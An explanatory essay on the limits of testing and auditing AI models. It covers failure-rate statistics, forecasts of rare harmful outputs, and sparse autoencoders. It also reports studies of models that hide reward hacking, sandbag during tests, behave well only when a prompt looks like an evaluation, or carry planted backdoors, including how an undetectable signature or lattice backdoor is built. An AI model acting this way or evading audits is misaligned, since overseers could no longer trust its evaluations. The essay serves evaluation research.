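Engineers who certify aircraft software have faced this problem for decades, because the failure rates they have to establish are extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long the testing would take. If a flight computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

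They also considered whether testers could save time by repairing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

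Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, looked at the same problem from the position of someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They calculated the chance that it will run for another *t* hours as

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. To establish a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours, testers must first observe a billion.

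An engineer who already has good reason to trust the program can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason. In one of their examples, a tester wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but she is willing to test it for only 1,000 hours. To reach that conclusion, she essentially has to believe it before testing begins.

A developer's past record also provides only limited support. If all *n* of a company's earlier products met some standard, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is 86% after five successes. This estimate assumes the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a language model trained in a new way.

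Other authors have cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their follow-up, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they proposed one. The limit depends on how much testing is practical, and faster computers have extended it. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the program that checks the results can be trusted.

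A developer can run millions of prompts through a language model, but people can't read millions of answers, so another model usually marks them. If this judge recognises no failures in 3,000 tests, the rule of three limits the rate of recognised failures to 1 in 1,000. But if the judge recognises only half of the harmful answers, the limit on the true rate is twice as high, at 1 in 500. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, no number of tests can put a limit on how often that harm occurs.

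### Two systems with the same failure rate

Testing also helps developers find flaws and repair them. Testers tend to find the flaws that cause the most failures first, so how much the repairs improve the system depends on how the failure rate is divided among the flaws. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

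Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, gave an extreme example of this in slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman 2018). He imagined two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles on average. One has 100 possible surprises and the other has 100,000, each far rarer. After a billion miles of testing, the first car's developers have seen every surprise about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second car's developers have seen 1% of its surprises, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

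The same argument works for any system that testers can sample. Suppose that two systems both fail once in 10,000 uses. One has ten flaws and the other has 100,000, and within each system all the flaws are equally common. The developers run a million tests, then perfectly repair every flaw they have seen:

| | Ten-flaw system | 100,000-flaw system |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each flaw | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
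| Failures expected in the tests | 100 | 100 |
| Different flaws found | 10 | About 100 |
| Flaws left after repair | Almost certainly none | About 99,900 |
| Share of the failure rate left | Below 0.01% | 99.9% |

Before the repairs, the two systems' failure rates were indistinguishable. Afterwards, the ten-flaw system is almost free of flaws, while the other fails almost as often as before, even though its developers repaired ten times as many flaws. Halving the second system's failure rate would take nearly 700 million tests, compared with about 70,000 for the ten-flaw system.

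A distribution has a *heavy tail* when very rare events together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, warns that if surprises on the road are distributed this way, developers may be unable to make a car safe enough just by driving it, waiting for failures and fixing them. Whether they are is an empirical question, and Koopman's slides mark the heavy tail with a question mark. His later newsletter, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, treats a heavy tail as expected for systems that operate in the open world. It compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots because both matter a great deal but are too rare to turn up in a modest sample.

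Repairing a neural network is more complicated than the example suggests. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found that retraining on one group of mistakes can correct some mistakes in other groups, so developers may remove some flaws they have never seen, but they can also add new ones. The blog post recommends using observed events to imagine whole classes of unusual situation. For example, if 100 of the rare flaws involved reflections on wet roads, the developers could test reflections in general instead of repairing 100 separate cases.

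### Counting the flaws seen once

The developers can tell which kind of system they have before making any repairs by counting how often each flaw appears. In a million tests, each flaw in the ten-flaw system appears about ten times, while almost every flaw that appears at all in the 100,000-flaw system appears exactly once. A large number of flaws seen only once suggests that many more remain unseen.

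The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that a test sets off flaw *i*, and let *N* be the number of tests. The chance that flaw *i* has not yet appeared is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ. The total failure rate of all the unseen flaws is therefore, on average,

*U* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ

Nobody can calculate *U* directly, because nobody knows the probabilities. But a flaw appears exactly once if one of the *N* tests sets it off and the other *N* − 1 don't, so the expected number of flaws seen once is

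*E*(*n*₁) = Σ *Np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

Dividing this by *N* gives almost the same sum as *U*. The only difference is one factor of 1 − *p*ᵢ, which is very close to 1 for a rare flaw. So the failure rate that remains hidden is approximately

*U* ≈ *n*₁ ÷ *N*

Here *n*₁ is the number of flaws the testers have seen exactly once. For the 100,000-flaw system, the estimate is about 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is nearly the whole failure rate. For the ten-flaw system, *n*₁ is almost certainly zero, so the estimate is zero too. Flaws could still remain, and the testers need more clean tests and the rule of three to put a limit on what they may have missed.

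The estimate is attractive for neural networks because it doesn't require a list of flaws or even a guess at how many there are. But testers still need to decide whether two failures come from the same flaw. For the parcel program, they can check whether both failures trace back to the same line of code. For a network, the four tests of a discrete defect matter again, especially the one about counting.

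The Good–Turing estimate is only as reliable as the testers' grouping of failures into flaws. If KataGo lost 100 of a million test games, each to a ring of a different shape, a human player might call this one flaw that appeared 100 times. Then *n*₁ is zero and no danger seems to remain. If each shape counts as a separate flaw, *n*₁ is 100 and nearly all of the danger remains. For someone planning repairs, failures count as one flaw if the same repair fixes them. By that standard, the human player's count would be badly misleading, because KataGo learned to handle some rings and stayed vulnerable to others. Testers can check their grouping by repairing one failure and retesting the rest, though with networks the result is often partial.

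### Forecasting from answers that look safe

When a test produces no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Testers can learn more from language models, because a safe-looking answer is one draw from a distribution that may also contain harmful answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict failures before anyone sees them. It measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand will almost certainly look harmless if a tester tries it once. But it is a thousand times more likely to produce the behaviour than a query with a probability of one in a million, and a developer can measure that difference.

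The most dangerous queries matter most, and a larger number of users will find more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues therefore try to predict how high the worst elicitation probability will rise as the number of queries grows. They first convert each probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score increases with the probability but spreads out the very small values. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Among the highest scores, they assume that the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

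log *S*(ψ) = *m*ψ + *b*

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds, ψₙ, is where *S* equals 1 ÷ *n*, so

ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*) ÷ *m*

The slope *m* is negative, so ψₙ rises with *n*. (The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in this last step, which doesn't follow from the line above.) A score ψ corresponds to the probability *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

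Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the scores of the worst 1% begin at −2.6 and those of the worst 0.1% at −2.0. If the line continues, each tenfold increase in queries adds another 0.6:

| One query in | Score it exceeds | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −2.6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.8 | 11% |

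A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no harmful behaviour. But the forecast suggests that at least one of 100,000 users will write a query that produces it in about one of every nine answers.

The straight line is based on *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many values tends towards one of three forms. With one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line is straight in the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with other regular trends in language models, so experiments are needed to check whether it fits a given behaviour.

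### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. The researchers then measured how likely several Claude models were to reply with a particular harmful sentence. They calculated this exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, without sampling any answers. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

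The straight-line method's forecast of the worst elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends it, did clearly worse. But the straight-line method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors are small in absolute terms, but a developer could still underestimate the probability of a failure by a factor of thousands.

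An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because it can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time and the bell-curve method 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate, which is the safer error.

Small errors in the tail can have large effects. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%, when too few test queries exceeded it to measure the share directly. The straight-line method was typically off by a factor of 6 or 7, while the bell curve was off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000.

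Measuring one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. When no query in the test set reached an elicitation probability of 50% but one in the larger set did, the method had predicted this 75% of the time. A developer relying on it would have had no warning in the remaining quarter of those cases.

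Developers can also miss a danger by looking only at the worst query. The chance of at least one harmful answer to *n* queries is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high in their data even though no single query was very likely to cause a failure.

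The researchers also tried the method on ordinary use, with 100,000 sets of instructions like those a company might give its chatbot, and multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown. Forecasts of the worst case were off by 5 percentage points on average, or 14 when none of the tested instructions had made the model prefer the bad option. When the researchers combined several questions into one measure, forecasts from the bell curve were about as accurate. A model's choice between two options may also be a poor guide to what it would do in a real task.

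These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because the researchers had to check them against the true answer. A popular chatbot receives billions of queries a day. A developer could extend the line to that scale, but no experiment in the paper shows that it stays straight that far.

### Borrowing failures from a worse model

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences because sampling takes a lot of compute. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 samples, a developer needs tens of thousands of answers to a single query to measure its rate well. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling*, an established method for estimating the probability of rare events, to reduce the number of answers needed.

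They draw the answers from an altered copy of the model that is more prone to the behaviour. Failures are then common enough to study. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by how much less likely it would have been from the original model:

estimate = (1 ÷ *k*) × Σ [*P*(*a*ᵢ) ÷ *Q*(*a*ᵢ)] × *h*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *k* is the number of answers, *P*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer *a*ᵢ, and *Q*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy gives it. The last term, *h*(*a*ᵢ), is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

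Suppose only one harmful answer is possible, and the original model gives it once in 10,000 times and the altered copy half the time. The weight is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. A tester who drew 500 samples from the original would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

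The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every answer that the original can. It can still be unreliable if the copy tends to give different harmful answers from the original, because most of the copy's harmful answers then get almost no weight and the result depends on the few that get a lot. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a copy that was more harmful than the original but otherwise close to it.

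Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers per query, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Even 10,000 ordinary samples give only a rough figure for rates that low, so the comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers of a commercial model usually don't have.

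### The same question, 10,000 times

The ordinary samples were informative in their own right. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five small open models with safety training. They first took one answer to each question by always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each:

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | With at least one in 10,000 |
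|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A developer who asked each question once would have concluded that four of the five models almost always refuse. More samples can also change which model looks safer. At first, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples each, it gave harmful answers to more.

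A small language model judged which answers were harmful, and with this many samples even rare mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would have at least one false alarm, close to the figure for Qwen. But the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the questions put to Olmo, so false alarms can't be that common for every model. False alarms may still account for part of the increase, and Angell and colleagues list the judge as a possible source of error.

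Rewording had an even larger effect than repetition. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each question, without trying to trick the model under test. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate was about one in eight million. When a paraphrase asked for the leading method to "encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%.

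That was the worst of 25 paraphrases, so it isn't typical. But two sentences with the same meaning can carry very different risks, which makes it hard to say which questions a model handles safely. A developer who records the original question as "passed" has learned very little about the paraphrase.

Angell and colleagues respond by measuring many queries and forecasting the risk of others from the same source. If *F*(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is τ or lower, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

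1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ

They tried this on their 7,725 paraphrases, using 30% to predict the rest, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, however, because they divided the paraphrases at random. Nearly every question in the part they predicted probably also appeared, worded differently, in the part they had measured. The result is therefore better evidence that developers can forecast the effect of new wordings than that they can forecast the effect of new questions.

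### When tests don't resemble use

Every method so far, including the rule of three and the straight line, assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that the reliability of ordinary software is defined only for a particular environment, and that an operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

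A distribution shift can make failures far more common. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes gave a bad answer 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip. If one test prompt in 100,000 resembled that one and the model handled all the others well, it would fail less than once in a million tests, so 3,000 tests without a failure would be no surprise. A company that used the same model to advise anglers might see failures thousands of times more often, even though every calculation based on the tests was correct.

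Attackers create a mismatch deliberately. If a question gets a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, a user who asks it once is unlikely to see that answer, but someone who asks it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. An attacker can also try other wordings and keep whichever works best, so it hardly matters how rare a prompt is in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, but they say real attackers may adapt.

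Developers can search for dangerous prompts instead of sampling prompts at random. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find prompts so strange that no user would write them, and may miss common ones. Finding a dangerous prompt proves that a flaw exists, but doesn't show how often it will matter. Developers also can't estimate a failure rate from a search that finds nothing, because the prompts weren't a random sample.

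The mismatch is hardest to deal with when the system itself responds to signs of a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Regulators could not have learned how much the cars polluted on the road by repeating that test. Training can produce a similar difference in a language model without anyone programming it, because the model's behaviour can come to depend on small cues. For example, the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code could do well on the standard questions and still misbehave when asked for Python formatting.

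Those models may not have recognised the standard questions as a test, but the reason they behaved well doesn't affect the statistics. If a model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like an evaluation, tests without failures put an upper limit on its failure rate only for prompts that look like evaluations. More such tests would lower that limit, but it still wouldn't apply to other prompts.

### Testing on real use

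Testers could avoid many of these problems by using prompts from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers build test sets from past conversations or run a small trial before a full release, but in their own experiments language models wrote the queries. Angell and colleagues used a public set of harmful questions and small sets of leading questions, partly because harmful answers to ordinary prompts are too rare to check efficiently by brute force. They propose simulating ordinary users as future work. So neither paper shows how well its method predicts failures in a real release.

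Past conversations also go out of date. People ask a better model to do things they wouldn't have asked of the old one. In a long conversation, each user message depends on the model's last answer, so when a developer replays an old conversation with a new model, the user's messages soon stop fitting the model's answers. A trial with real users avoids this, but somebody still has to recognise the failures. OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update with real users and still released it.

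Jones and colleagues also propose continuing to measure after release. A developer would track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and use the fitted line to forecast how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely. This would catch gradual changes in what users ask, and the developer could correct the line with new evidence. It would work less well against an attacker whose first dangerous prompt succeeds.

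Makers of self-driving cars have much more experience of counting failures in use. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Koopman (2025) gives reasons to distrust the totals. Companies have an incentive to select favourable data. Roads keep changing, which may make earlier miles irrelevant, and so may every software update, which he suggests might come weekly. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without one. If an update makes that experience irrelevant, then after a further week without failure the formula gives only an even chance of one more such week.

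Language models change at least as often, and not only through new training. The bugs that caused Claude's bad answers in 2025 were all outside the weights, so testing only the weights would have missed them.

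## What can inspecting a model's internals rule out?

Tests provide little evidence about how a model will respond to prompts unlike those tested. But the model's weights are the same for every prompt, so an inspector who could interpret them might find a dangerous behaviour that no test had triggered, or even show that the model has no such behaviour.

### The hope of a complete list

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used toy models to show how features can share neurons. They wanted to separate these features because if inspectors could list every feature in a network, they could check the whole list for anything connected with deception or manipulation. They might also notice dangers that nobody had thought to test for. This hope is known as *enumerative safety*. A complete list would support claims about the whole network, whereas tests only sample its answers.

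An inspector with the list would still have to know how the network uses its features. The toxic persona feature seems to have been in GPT-4o before any harmful training, so finding it on a list would not show that the model was dangerous. Features that are harmless alone can also be harmful in combination. The dictionary OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature had 2.1 million entries, which makes about 2.2 trillion pairs to check.

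Elhage and colleagues saw two main ways to get a list of a network's features. Developers could train networks that have no superposition, so that each neuron stands for one feature. A penalty on activations achieved this in the toy models, but large networks would probably perform much worse without superposition. Developers could instead train a network as usual and have researchers work out its features afterwards, but the researchers wouldn't know how many to look for.

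### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

Much of the field has tried the second way, using sparse autoencoders. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations for every token. Each record is a list of numbers, *x*. They then train a small separate network to rewrite *x* in two stages:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x*′ = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

The list *f* has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and usually has many more numbers than *x*. Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one entry, and *x*′ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild *x* from the entries that are active. Training lowers the loss

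‖*x* − *x*′‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each record from only a few of them. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Finally, a language model usually reads the passages that activate an entry and writes a short description of it.

The earlier toy layer had directions for a stop sign (1, 0), snow (−0.5, 0.87) and dusk (−0.5, −0.87). A stop sign in snow gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with the three true directions can reconstruct these by setting two entries to 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary has room for a fourth entry, training can halve the penalty by adding one for "stop sign in snow". The "stop sign" entry then stays at zero for stop signs in snow, so an inspector who relied on it would miss them. When a stop sign appears in snow at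 dusk, both activations are zero, so the autoencoder detects no features.

The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose that a single feature is present with strength *a*, and its entry has a direction of length 1. The autoencoder does best by minimising (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives

*f* = *a* − λ ÷ 2

With the penalty weight λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 appears as 0.9, and a feature of strength 0.1 or less disappears. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the autoencoder's design to reduce the penalty's side effects and got better results than with the usual training.

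### What the list leaves out

An autoencoder is most likely to miss rare features. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of the researchers, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. An entry for such a person would hardly lower the autoencoder's average loss. Yet a flaw can depend on a rare subject, as in the model trained on poisoned fish recipes.

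Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they have to judge dictionaries by their usefulness. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from one such test, which was to detect prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. Their baseline was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained it on 4,046 labelled prompts and tested it on different datasets with new jailbreaks.

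The linear probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones nearly perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks. No single entry in the autoencoder's dictionary could separate them, even in the training data. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction, *x*′, instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. An inspector who reads only the dictionary would miss that information because it is in the residue, *x* − *x*′.

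The autoencoders did help the team notice misleading formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on that kind of task with simpler methods. They add in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that a low reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well an autoencoder does on tasks people care about.

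Linear probes have been successful, but they can't make enumerative safety achievable, because a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is meant to detect and so can't reveal a danger nobody has thought of. Autoencoders were attractive because they need no labels. Smith and colleagues still expect them to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, but decided to give research on them lower priority. They also doubt that a model has one true set of concepts to find. If it doesn't, "every feature" has no definite meaning, and inspectors can't know when their list is complete.

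### Words that a model has not said

A more recent tool, the *Jacobian lens*, produces a much shorter list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic researchers published in July 2026, uses it to find words that a model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it ever says them. The researchers measure how a small change in one layer's activations, *h*, would change the last layer's activations at the same token and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

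*J* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) ÷ ∂*h*

Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a readable list of words. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context.

In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", although the model had not written that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. The lens can therefore help with models that behave well only when a prompt looks like a test.

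However, the basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the part that the lens describes. Anthropic reports that without that part, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but lost its more complex abilities. If "trick" never appears on the list, that may be some evidence against a flaw that needs several steps of silent reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence against a flaw that works more like a habit.

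### Audits of planted flaws

Researchers have tested such tools in blind audits of models with planted flaws. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench*.

People can't repeat such an audit once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. Its 56 target models combine 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor can always talk to the target, and in most runs it has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right:

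| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that has the target continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the beginnings of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Records of earlier audits by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools inspects the model's internals. Tools that do so helped most on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but having the model continue raw text raised it to 86.6%. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

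Some of the differences behind these averages are large. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor identified this in only one of 16 runs without extra tools. A sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight by revealing features connected with regulation. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. On a model that cheated at impossible programming tasks, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it often produced false confessions of misbehaviour.

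Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the auditor would accuse a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included sound models in an audit at the UK AI Security Institute. *Sandbagging* means hiding a capability during tests. One team prepared two sandbagging models, password-locked like those described earlier, and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A team of three or four auditors had to tell which models were sandbagging:

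| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes for deception | Further training of the models |
| Models judged correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagging model, but they also responded to the distracting habits. In the second phase, training on a single correct answer recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement alone did not prove sandbagging.

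The audit involved only five models and one team of auditors. Their opponents were trying to deceive them, so accidental flaws may be easier to find. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which showed some promise, but only after they knew the answers.

### Why a clean audit proves less

An auditor can show that a model has a planted flaw with one convincing example. To show that a model has no flaws, she would have to rule out every kind of flaw under every condition. A failed search can't do this, but it is some evidence that flaws are absent if she knows how often her methods succeed.

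Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a flaw like those in *AuditBench*, and her audit finds such flaws 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the probability that the model has such a flaw is

(0.5 × 0.42) ÷ (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) ≈ 30%

The average success rate on the hardest models was 22.2%. At that rate, the probability would fall only from 50% to 44%. Both calculations overstate how much an audit can rule out, since *AuditBench* counts an audit as successful if one of ten guesses is right, and a real auditor would not know which guess was right. They also apply only to kinds of flaw that people have planted.

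Planted flaws may also be unusually visible. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 answers, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameter names apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only one of 30 answers after the researchers renamed them from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`.

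The researchers collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could see the conversation, and in some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target's activations: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, or a tool that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved its predictions, and they didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either.

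Narrow training on a planted behaviour often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the natural cases, the cause was part of the prompt, such as the word `max`. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but rarely the connection between them. Descriptions from the tool that puts activations into words included the connection in 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered.

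A simple change to the prompt could explain all of these behaviours, and the predictor could read the activations but not alter them. Other natural flaws might leave clearer traces. Still, a tool's success with planted flaws is weak evidence that it would have found a natural one.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better tools might find many more flaws, but a dishonest developer could still hide some from them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits.

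Their first method works on any network and uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a part to the network that checks whether some digits of the application are a valid signature of the rest, and approves the loan if they are. They prove that no efficient tester without the key can find even one application that the altered network treats differently from the original, assuming the existence of *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. An inspector who read the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

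The second method hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the input. The weights *g*ᵢ and the shifts *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the *w*ᵢ. The dishonest company picks a secret key *k*, then chooses each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to the input moves the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and a total of −1.5 (refusal) becomes about +1.5 (approval).

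The theorem for this method assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the assumption holds, no *polynomial-time* algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size) can distinguish the tampered weights from properly random ones with any useful reliability. The company can run the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers.

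Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for a one-layer ReLU network, under a different assumption. Neither result covers a modern language model, in which training changes all the layers. The paper leaves open whether the hidden kind of backdoor could survive further training.

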